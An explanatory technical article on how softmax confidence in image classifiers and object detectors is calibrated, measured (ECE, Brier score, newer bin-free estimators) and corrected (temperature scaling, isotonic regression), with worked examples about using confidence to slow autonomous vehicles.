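# Classifier confidence as a signal for cautious control

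## What a classifier's confidence is and how a controller could use it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In a vehicle or a mobile robot, the picture comes from a camera, and the classes are things that matter for driving, such as clear road, pedestrian or debris. Most such classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples. A neural classifier gives every class a number between 0 and 1, and engineers usually read the largest as the classifier's confidence in its answer.

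A controller could use a classifier's confidence to decide how carefully to act. When confidence is low, the machine could slow down, stop or ask a person for help. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argued that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when deciding whether to brake if its detection network cannot detect with confidence whether an obstacle lies ahead. Whether this is good advice depends on what the number measures, which is less than the word "confidence" suggests.

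### From logits to a score

The last layer of the network computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and they need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax value of class i is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

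Suppose a classifier gives an image logits of 2.0 for "clear road", 1.0 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "debris". Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1.105, which add up to 11.212. Dividing each by the sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier outputs "clear road" with a confidence of 0.66.

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 give the same three probabilities, although every class now has a very low raw score. The softmax function divides a total of 1 among the listed classes, so a picture that resembles none of them still gets probabilities that add up to 1.

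A controller needs one number rather than a whole vector, and there are several ways to get it. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, name two common ones, the maximum and the entropy. The maximum is simply the largest softmax value. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely, which is about 1.10 for three classes. The entropy in the worked case is about 0.85 nats, much closer to the maximum than one might expect from a confidence of 0.66. Another option is the margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest probabilities, which is 0.42 here.

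These scores can disagree, as two made-up vectors with the same maximum show:

| Clear road, pedestrian, debris | Maximum | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

A rule based on the maximum treats the last two rows alike. A rule based on entropy makes the controller more cautious for the bottom row, where the doubt is spread over two alternatives, while one based on the margin makes it more cautious for the middle row, where "pedestrian" is a close second. With only two classes, all three scores rank predictions in the same order. With more classes, the choice of score affects which doubts slow the vehicle down. None of the three scores reflects the fact that mistaking a pedestrian for clear road is worse than the reverse.

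### What training does to the probabilities

The usual training objective is cross-entropy. For each training image, the loss is minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the correct class. In the worked case, the loss is 0.42 if the road really is clear and 1.42 if a pedestrian is standing there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the images.

In principle this favours accurate probabilities. Suppose a hundred images look the same to the network, and seventy show clear road while thirty show a pedestrian. If the network gives "clear road" a probability of 0.70, its average loss is 0.61. If it gives 0.95, its loss is slightly lower on the seventy images but much higher on the thirty, and the average rises to 0.93. Even a probability of 0.50 does better than that, with an average loss of 0.69. Guo and colleagues note that the expected loss is lowest if and only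 if the model recovers the true probabilities. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) includes a short, previously known proof of a related result, which also explains where entropy comes from. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting its own belief, and that expected loss equals the entropy of the belief. In the worked case, 0.85 nats is the average loss to expect if the probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 are right. The proof doesn't show that they are right, and Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a report can be optimal given a belief that matches reality badly.

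Unlike the hundred identical images, the pictures in a real training set are mostly distinct, and each has a single label. A network with enough weights can treat nearly every picture as a separate case, in which the label's share is 100 percent. The loss keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 1, but it never reaches its minimum, because softmax gives exactly 1 only for infinite logits. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) describes how training therefore keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after the network makes no more errors on the training set.

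In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) traced this push to the size of the logits. Multiplying all logits by the same number greater than 1 leaves the winning class unchanged and raises its probability. Doubling the logits in the worked case, to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, raises the probability of "clear road" from 0.66 to 0.86. If the road is clear, the loss drops from 0.42 to 0.15. If there is a pedestrian, the loss rises from 1.42 to 2.15, but once the network gets nearly every training picture right, few misclassified pictures remain to counter the push toward larger logits. When Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average size of its logits kept growing as training went on.

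Guo and colleagues observed the same process on unseen data. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and tracked its performance on test images. Late in training, the test loss rose even as the share of wrong answers fell from 29 to 27 percent. The network was becoming more accurate while its probability estimates got worse, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy has little reason to stop training early. Larger networks and networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights tended to have less trustworthy confidence, though Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

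*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test pictures that a strong image classifier of the time got wrong. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14 percent confidence and the other "stone wall" with 87.63 percent. A controller that acts when confidence is above 0.8 would have acted on both wrong labels.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one vector

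Better-fitted probabilities would not remove every difficulty, because a classifier can be unsure for two different reasons. One is that the image lacks the information needed to decide, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a dark upright shape by the roadside at dusk may be a person or a post, and training on more pictures of dusk would not help the classifier tell which. The other is that the training set contained nothing like the image, as might happen with a sharp picture of an overturned lorry seen from below. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it.

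Hüllermeier and Waegeman use coins to show why a single probability distribution cannot separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias and counts every bias as equally likely. Similarly, a softmax vector of 0.5 and 0.5 doesn't show whether the two classes are equally likely for that input or the classifier lacks the information to estimate their probabilities.

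A classifier may not spread its confidence evenly across the classes when given an unfamiliar picture. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing it could be anywhere from low to high, and it could differ between networks trained on the same data. Pearce and colleagues are less pessimistic. In the tests they review, softmax scores distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images well above chance, so they do carry some signal, though an unreliable one.

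Several networks together can reveal what one conceals. In an ensemble, engineers train a number of networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average their softmax vectors. Mukhoti and colleagues use a standard identity to split the entropy of that average:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement between the members

If two networks each output 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes, their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats and so does each network's own output. The disagreement is therefore zero, and the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the scene. If one network outputs 0.99 and 0.01 and the other outputs 0.01 and 0.99, the average and its entropy are the same as before, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06 nats. The remaining 0.64 nats is disagreement, a sign that the training data did not settle the answer. A vehicle with only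 one of these two networks would have received a confidence of 0.99.

The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than the formula suggests. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, and that the disagreement term can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the boundary also depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap when the classifier has one measurement may become separable when it has two, so uncertainty that is irreducible with a camera alone may disappear once the vehicle also carries a laser scanner.

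The distinction still has some use for control. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must decide at once, but a vehicle can often put off the decision. Slowing down is a sensible response to the dark shape at dusk, because it may become recognizable as a person as the car gets closer. Approaching the overturned lorry gives the same network a larger picture of something it never learned, so it may be better to stop or call for help. A rule based on one softmax vector has to treat both situations alike.

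### The control loop and its conditions

The rule is part of a feedback loop. The camera takes an image, the classifier turns it into a softmax vector, and a formula reduces the vector to a score. The rule converts the score into a speed, the motors and brakes carry it out, and the camera takes the next image from a slightly different position. The vehicle's actions therefore affect the images on which its later confidence depends. Scoring a classifier on a fixed set of photographs does not capture this effect.

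Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, built such a loop into a small driverless racing car that drives between coloured cones. The car's main software locates the cones with a camera and a laser scanner, plans a path, and requests a speed and a steering angle. A separate classifier uses the camera image to assign the track ahead to one of seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right. If the classifier's uncertainty is high, the controller scales down the requested speed before it reaches the vehicle's control unit. For example, if a hard left appears to be coming but the classifier is unsure, the car slows until the classifier is more certain. The classifier is a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes such as "medium or hard left", so the car is not a test of plain softmax confidence,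 although the same loop could use a softmax score.

For any such loop to make a vehicle safer, the score has to be low when the answer is wrong. Manchingal and colleagues report encouraging signs for their network on recorded images. Its average entropy was 0.61 for correctly recognised straights and 2.45 where it mistook a hard right for a medium one. (The figures must be in bits, since the maximum for seven classes is 1.95 nats, or 2.81 bits.) A standard convolutional network misclassified about a third of the test images, yet had lower average entropy. In *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey of ways to check a robot's vision while it works, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) warn that confident errors are frequent when robots meet data unlike their training data. An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately by altering the input slightly.

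The score also has to fall early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop, and a half-second delay in computing and braking adds another 10. If confidence drops only when an obstacle is 30 metres away, the car will slow down but still hit it, even though the warning was correct. More informative scores can take longer to compute, which leaves less distance for braking. An ensemble of five networks, for example, needs roughly five times the computation of one.

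Finally, the fallback action has to be safer than carrying on. Rahman and colleagues list the usual options: handing control to a simpler system or a human operator, or switching to a fail-safe mode. They call the simpler system "less-capable-but-safe", but a designer has to show that it is safe. A person who was not watching the road needs time to understand what is happening. Hard braking on a motorway endangers the car behind. A robot that stops because it can't confidently classify an object may keep receiving the same image and the same low score, and never move again unless somebody has given it a way to recover.

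The fallback has to be worthwhile across all the times it is triggered, including those when the classifier was right. If one low score in twenty accompanies a real error, the vehicle slows down needlessly nineteen times for every time it helps. That may be acceptable when the fallback is easing off the accelerator on a quiet street, but an emergency stop in fast traffic could easily cause more accidents than it prevents.

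## How calibration is measured

A rule that sets a car's speed from a confidence of 0.95 has to rest on how often answers with that score are wrong. If about one in twenty is wrong, and the match holds at every other score too, the classifier is calibrated. Guo and colleagues write the condition with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = t) = t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

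A classifier is calibrated if, among the inputs that receive confidence t, it gets a fraction t right. Calibration applies to groups of inputs, because a single answer is either right or wrong. It also depends on which inputs are in the group, so a classifier may be calibrated on dry roads and overconfident in snow.

No finite test set is enough to check the condition exactly, because confidence is a continuous number and a score of 0.9513 may occur only once in thousands of frames. Engineers instead group frames with similar scores and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

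### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots this comparison. The engineer divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, usually ten to twenty of equal width, and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. For a calibrated classifier the points lie on the diagonal, and for an overconfident one they lie below it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence rather than its midpoint. If nearly all scores in the top bin are above 0.99, a point drawn at the midpoint, 0.95, would make an accuracy of 0.97 look like underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many frames each bin holds, so a bin with twelve frames looks as reliable as one with nine thousand.

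The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the frames:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n} \left| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right|$$

Here B is the number of bins, n_b the number of frames in bin b, and n the total. Take an invented test set of 10,000 frames that fall into just two groups:

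| | Top group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Weight × gap | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 |
| Errors implied by the confidence | 90 | 300 |
| Errors made | 180 | 500 |

The ECE is 0.009 + 0.020 = 0.029, or about three percentage points. This average understates the risk in the top group, which contains 180 errors where its confidence implies 90. A car would drive at full speed on those frames, whereas a sensible rule would already have slowed it on the lower group.

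If an engineer corrects only the lower group's confidence, to 0.50, the ECE falls from 0.029 to 0.009, but the car still makes the same 180 errors at full speed. Correcting the top group's confidence to 0.98 would not remove those errors either, but it would let a designer choose the speed for an error rate of 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

### What the average leaves out

Each of the two groups in this example is uniform, but real bins mix frames with different scores, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 500 frames with confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.99, and another 500 with confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.91. The bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE, although every score in it is off by 0.07. On the 500 frames with confidence 0.98, the classifier makes 45 errors where its scores imply 10.

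*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a harsher case, in which the gap is 20 percentage points at every score but alternates between positive and negative over 25 cycles. The true squared error is 0.04, and ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of it.

More bins would reduce the cancellation, but each bin would then hold fewer frames, and its accuracy would depend more on chance. In a bin of 20 frames with confidence 0.95, a calibrated classifier should get 19 right on average. If it gets 18 right by chance, the bin shows a gap of 0.05 even though the classifier is calibrated. Because the ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of canceling out. Chatterjee and Barber derive an expected squared error of about B/(6n), for B bins and n frames, for a perfectly calibrated binary forecaster whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.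 With 1,000 frames, the typical gap is therefore 0.04 for ten bins and 0.13 for a hundred.

The number of bins can change which network appears better calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared many versions of one image classifier and found a nearly linear relationship between ECE and error rate. The more accurate networks appeared better calibrated with some bin counts and worse with others. Minderer and colleagues explain that small bins bias ECE upward less for accurate networks, because their results vary less. A published ECE means little without the number of bins and frames used to compute it.

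Averaging can also hide errors on rare classes. Suppose the classifier gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.001 on each of 9,000 frames, and 90 of those frames show a pedestrian. Pedestrians are then ten times as common as predicted, but the gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency is only 0.009. The usual ECE leaves out even that gap, because it covers only the class with the highest probability in each frame.

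Researchers distinguish three calibration conditions. Top-label calibration, defined at the start of this section, concerns only the class with the highest probability. Class-wise calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies for each class separately. For example, among frames with a pedestrian probability of 0.10, one in ten must show a pedestrian. Full-vector calibration requires this match for the whole list of probabilities at once.

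The difference between top-label, class-wise and full-vector calibration matters for braking. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.6 to clear road, 0.1 to pedestrian and 0.3 to debris on many frames, of which 60 percent are clear, 30 percent show a pedestrian and 10 percent show debris. Its top-label calibration is perfect, although pedestrians appear three times as often as predicted. Class-wise calibration would reveal this error but can miss others. A classifier might assign 0.5 to clear road on two equally large sets of frames, with pedestrian as the runner-up in one set and debris in the other. If the road is clear in 60 percent of the first set and 40 percent of the second, it is clear in 50 percent of the frames overall, so the class-wise check shows no error. Lane points out that full-vector calibration could matter in safety-critical uses, where the right action depends on less likely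 outcomes with severe consequences.

### Remedies and what they cost

Many of the alternatives combine the same gaps in a different way. On the 10,000 frames they give very different values:

| Measure | Treatment of the gaps | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Weighted by number of frames | 0.029 |
| Root-mean-square error | Squared, weighted, then square root | 0.064 |
| Equal weight per bin | Plain average of the two gaps | 0.105 |
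| Maximum calibration error | Largest gap only | 0.20 |
| Signed error | Accuracy minus confidence, weighted | −0.029 |

Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which would seem to include driving. In this example, however, it equals the error of the lower group, where the car is already cautious, and would not change if the top group made 400 errors instead of 180. It is also noisy, because a single bin with few frames can determine it. The signed error shows whether the classifier is overconfident, as it is here, or underconfident, but opposite errors in different bins cancel.

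Equal-mass bins avoid the problem of nearly empty bins. The engineer sorts the frames by confidence and puts the same number in each bin. With ten such bins in the example, nine would cover the top group, which is where a speed rule needs detail. According to Lane, estimates from equal-mass bins have less bias than those from equal-width bins. However, equal-mass bins give less detail where scores are scarce. In the example, one bin would cover every score below 0.99.

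A class-wise error repeats the calculation for each class and averages the results, so frequent classes don't outweigh rare ones. It needs enough examples of each rare class, and twenty pedestrians in a test set are too few for ten bins. When there are hundreds of classes, most probabilities are close to zero, and their small gaps lower the average. One variant in Lane's review therefore ignores probabilities below 0.01, but in driving this could exclude the pedestrian probabilities that matter.

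Binning is impractical for measuring full-vector calibration with more than a few classes. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 66 possible vectors for three classes and 92,378 for ten. Kernel estimators avoid bins by comparing each frame with all the others and giving more weight to those with similar vectors. The user must choose how quickly that weight falls with distance. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that such an estimator converges with unlimited data, but that the best rate for a finite test set remains unclear.

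### Scores that a vague forecaster cannot game

A classifier can score well on all these measures even if its confidence does not distinguish easy frames from hard ones, and more data will not fix this. The classifier in the example is right on 93.2 percent of the 10,000 frames. If an engineer replaced every confidence with 0.932, the ECE would be exactly zero, but a speed rule based on confidence would set the same speed for a clear motorway and for a dark shape at the roadside.

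The Brier score and the log loss penalise this. For one image, the Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

For the earlier softmax vector of 0.66 for clear road, 0.24 for pedestrian and 0.10 for debris, the Brier score is 0.18 if the road is clear and 1.02 if a pedestrian is there. The log loss is the training loss from the previous section, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, averaged over test images. It has no upper limit, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9999 has a log loss of at least 9.2, so a handful of very confident errors can dominate the average. The Brier score for a single image is at most 2.

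Like the log loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and a few lines of algebra show why. Consider only whether an answer is right, and suppose its true chance of being right is q while the classifier reports c. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The other term is smallest when c equals q, so hedging towards the average adds the same penalty as exaggerating by the same amount.

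Over a whole test set, the Brier score for right and wrong answers splits into three parts. Write a for the overall accuracy, w_g for the share of frames in group g, c_g for their confidence and a_g for their accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (c_g - a_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_g w_g (a_g - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

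The calibration term is the ECE with each group's gap squared. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the overall accuracy, so changing the confidences cannot reduce it. The formula is exact when all frames in a group have the same confidence, as they do in the example.

| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Log loss | ECE |
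|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.0041 | 0.0207 | 0.0634 | 0.0467 | 0.170 | 0.029 |
| Always 0.932 | 0 | 0 | 0.0634 | 0.0634 | 0.248 | 0 |
| Corrected to 0.98 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.0207 | 0.0634 | 0.0426 | 0.158 | 0 |

The vague forecaster has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score and log loss of the three. It has no resolution, the property a cautious controller would have used.

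Proper scores mix calibration with accuracy, so a good score does not show that the confidences are right. Minderer and colleagues found that both scores were highly correlated with the plain error rate. To compare calibration, they calculated the score that each network's error rate would predict and looked at the remainder. The ranking of network families stayed largely the same as under ECE, which gave them some reassurance that the ranking did not come from their choice of bins. Proper scores are also still averages over all frames. In the example, the lower group accounts for about 62 percent of the Brier score, although a sensible rule would already have slowed the car in those frames.

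### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved away from fixed bins. Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE, which needs no settings. It sorts the test frames by score and calculates the difference between each frame's outcome (1 or 0) and its score. It then multiplies each difference by the next frame's and averages the products. Neighbouring frames have almost the same score, so any miscalibration shifts both differences in the same direction and makes their product positive on average. The random variation in each outcome is independent of the next, so it averages out. For the 10,000 frames, the result would be close to 0.0041, the calibration term of the Brier score.

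The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls well below it only if accuracy jumps erratically between neighbouring scores. Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on four language models that label product reviews as positive or negative, and it followed the reference value more closely than binned estimates did. Ten bins worked well for two of the models but inconsistently for the other two, and a developer could not have known this beforehand. The method is for yes-or-no outcomes, so it suits top-label confidence, where the outcome is whether the answer was right, but not a full vector of class probabilities.

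In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) measure calibration by using part of the test set to fit a function that corrects the scores, then checking on the rest whether the correction helps. For the absolute error of a single score, only the direction of the correction matters. If the function lowers the score of a held-out frame, the estimator adds the score minus the outcome, and if the function raises it, the estimator adds the outcome minus the score. In the example, a good function lowers the scores in both groups, and the average is again 0.029. A poor function sometimes moves scores in the wrong direction, which reduces the total, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error.

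The same approach can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, so that they don't cancel out. This is more useful to a vehicle designer than a single total, because underconfidence causes delays, while overconfidence can cause a collision.

Berta and colleagues compared estimators on classifiers whose calibration error was known. To create these, they took predictions from 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers, learned from real outcomes how accuracy varied with the scores, and drew new labels from that relationship. For the absolute error of binary classifiers, their default method was statistically tied with 15 equal-mass bins, and a variant of it was slightly ahead. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98 percent of trials. For multiclass vectors, the new method, V-ECE, was clearly the most accurate, although it typically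 recovered only about 72 percent of the true error. The one existing alternative, a kernel estimator, overestimated the error in 99 percent of trials. The ranking may differ for a driving network, because all the classifiers worked on tables of data rather than camera images, and many of the binary ones were well calibrated to begin with.

Equal-mass bins remain a reasonable default for measuring top-label calibration despite the newer methods, and a bin-free estimate is a useful check on them. Lane reaches a similar view from an earlier experiment by Kängsepp and colleagues, in which 15 equal-mass bins did surprisingly well, especially for ranking methods of correcting confidence. For whole vectors of confidence scores, V-ECE currently has the best evidence.

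None of these estimators can certify that a classifier is calibrated. Chatterjee and Barber restate a proof that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with the score, every estimator of the squared error is badly wrong for some distribution, however large the test set. Their own estimate and that of Berta and colleagues are too low on average, so a high value is good evidence of miscalibration. A safety case needs evidence that the classifier is calibrated, and a low value is only weak evidence of that.

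A designer who has already fixed a speed threshold can use a simpler measure, the proportion of frames above it that the classifier gets wrong, which needs no bins. With 180 errors in 9,000 frames, the error rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.3 percent. This interval assumes that frames are independent, but consecutive video frames tend to share errors, so an interval that accounted for this would be wider.

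### Detectors and the objects they miss

Vehicles mostly use object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find and give each box a class and a confidence. To measure calibration, engineers first match these boxes to the ones human annotators drew. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. A box with the right class and an IoU above 0.5 generally counts as correct.

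The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), introduced in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), applies the ECE formula to boxes instead of images. Precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, replaces accuracy. The boxes can also be binned by position and size, which showed that calibration gets worse towards the edges of the image. This matters for a car because people step into the road from the side. Binning this finely takes a lot of data, because five bins for each of confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 3,125 in all. Lane reports that the 2020 paper skipped bins with fewer than eight boxes, which discards a significant share of the data. Detectors also produce many boxes with scores near zero, and these can dominate the average.

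D-ECE treats a box with an IoU of 0.51 as equal to a perfect fit. A localisation-aware version compares confidence with precision multiplied by average IoU. If boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 90 percent of the time and have an average IoU of 0.7, the gap is zero under D-ECE and 0.9 − 0.63 = 0.27 under the localisation-aware measure. A detector that does well on the second measure gives lower scores to badly placed boxes, so its confidence is no longer the probability that an object is there. That probability may be more useful to a controller that has to decide whether to brake, while one that has to steer around the object also needs its position.

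Neither measure accounts for missed objects, because the detector gives them no confidence score. If a detector reports 100 boxes at a confidence of 0.9 and 90 are correct, its D-ECE is zero whether the scenes contained 90 objects or 140. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) acknowledges that its definition of calibration leaves out missed objects, and *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticizes most evaluation methods for not explaining how to include them.

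An ensemble of detectors can score an object that some of its networks miss. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) groups similar boxes from several networks and averages their confidences, counting a network that drew no box as 0. If two of five networks each find an object with a confidence of 0.9, the average is 0.36. An object that all five miss still has no score.

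The threshold for reporting a box matters too, because raising it turns weak detections into misses. Evaluations often set it at 0.3 or 0.5 by convention. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cautions that better-calibrated scores alone do not guarantee a given miss rate.

In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) estimate the probability that a region is free of objects. They trained a network to estimate how densely objects occur at each point of an image, and used these densities to calculate the probability that any given region contains none. To test this on street scenes, they placed 50 random boxes in each image and compared the predicted probabilities that boxes were free with how often they were.

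They compared this with segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel and the probability that a region is free is the product of its pixels' probabilities. This product shrinks quickly as pixels are added, so a thousand pixels that are each 99.9 percent likely to be road give only 37 percent for the whole box. With boxes of 1,000 pixels, one segmentation network had an ECE of 0.22, while the new method, built on the same network design, had one of 0.003.

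The smaller figure is limited evidence of good calibration because the test was lenient. It counted a box as free if the box contained no object's centre, so a box over the side of a lorry could pass. A box of 1,000 pixels covers only about a two-thousandth of the image. Even with twenty objects in view, it would contain a centre roughly once in a hundred times, so a constant forecast of 0.99 would score about as well. When Riedlinger and colleagues required that the box not overlap any object, which is closer to what a car needs, the ECE for boxes of this size rose to between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the network.

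Riedlinger and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.99 for two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. They had to treat the detectors' internal object scores like pixel probabilities to get a probability of free space. An error that large can arise only if the resulting free-space probabilities are near 0 while almost every box is free, so it reflects the conversion more than the boxes the detectors normally report. The standard detectors still did better at ordinary detection, with average precision of 57 and 59 percent, compared with 49 to 55 percent for the new networks.

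## Correcting confidence and separating right answers from wrong ones

Engineers can correct a miscalibrated classifier without retraining it. They run the finished network on held-out images, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and fit a small function that adjusts each raw confidence to match accuracy more closely. This helps a designer who wants a score of 0.98 to mean two errors in a hundred, but it often doesn't help a vehicle distinguish the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

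### Temperature scaling

The most popular correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature shrinks the differences between logits and spreads the probability more evenly, while a temperature below 1 makes the classifier more confident. In the earlier example, the logits were 2.0 for clear road, 1.0 for pedestrian and 0.1 for debris. Dividing them by T = 2 gives 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05. Their exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1.051, which add up to 5.418, so the probabilities are about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. Confidence in "clear road" has dropped from 0.66 to 0.50.

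The classifier still chooses "clear road". Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and so does softmax, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the same sum. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change the classifier's accuracy on any set of images.

To find T, the engineer keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the value that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out images. Guo and colleagues report that this takes a fraction of a second.

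A single temperature cannot fully correct both groups in the 10,000-frame example. Suppose there are only two classes, so confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. The top group's confidence of 0.99 comes from a gap of 4.60, and the lower group's 0.70 from a gap of 0.85. A temperature of 1.18 would lower the top group's confidence to its true accuracy of 0.98, but no finite temperature would lower the other group's to 0.50. The log loss over all frames is lowest at about T = 1.23, which gives confidences of 0.977 and 0.67. This reduces the ECE from 0.029 to 0.020, and most of the remaining error comes from the lower group.

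Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead choose the temperature at which average confidence equals overall accuracy. In the two-class example this gives T = 1.40 and confidences of 0.964 and 0.65. The averages match only because the top group has become underconfident by enough to offset the lower group's overconfidence, and the ECE is back at 0.029. On real images the two methods hardly differed. For one network on CIFAR-100, the usual method gave a temperature of 2.14 and cut the ECE from 19.9 to 5.3 percent, while matching the averages gave 2.28 and 4.8 percent. All eight networks that Clarté and colleagues tested needed a temperature above 1, so all were initially overconfident.

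### Corrections with more freedom

Histogram binning sorts held-out frames into bins by confidence and replaces every score in a bin with that bin's accuracy. Isotonic regression also corrects scores with a step function, but it chooses the steps from the data and ensures that the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. Either method would give the example's two groups scores of 0.98 and 0.50, which would remove all the calibration error on the frames used for fitting.

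This freedom has drawbacks. Each step needs enough held-out frames to estimate its accuracy, and all frames on a step receive the same score, so the controller can no longer distinguish a raw score of 0.91 from one of 0.99 if both fall on the same step. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of two bins if the upper one happens to have a higher error rate. With more than two classes, Guo and colleagues corrected each class separately and then rescaled the results to sum to 1, which sometimes changed the chosen class and lowered accuracy.

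The simpler method did better in their measurements. The table gives the ECE in percent for four of their tests. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

| Network and images | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 5-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
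| 152-layer network, ImageNet | 5.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 50-layer network, car models | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |

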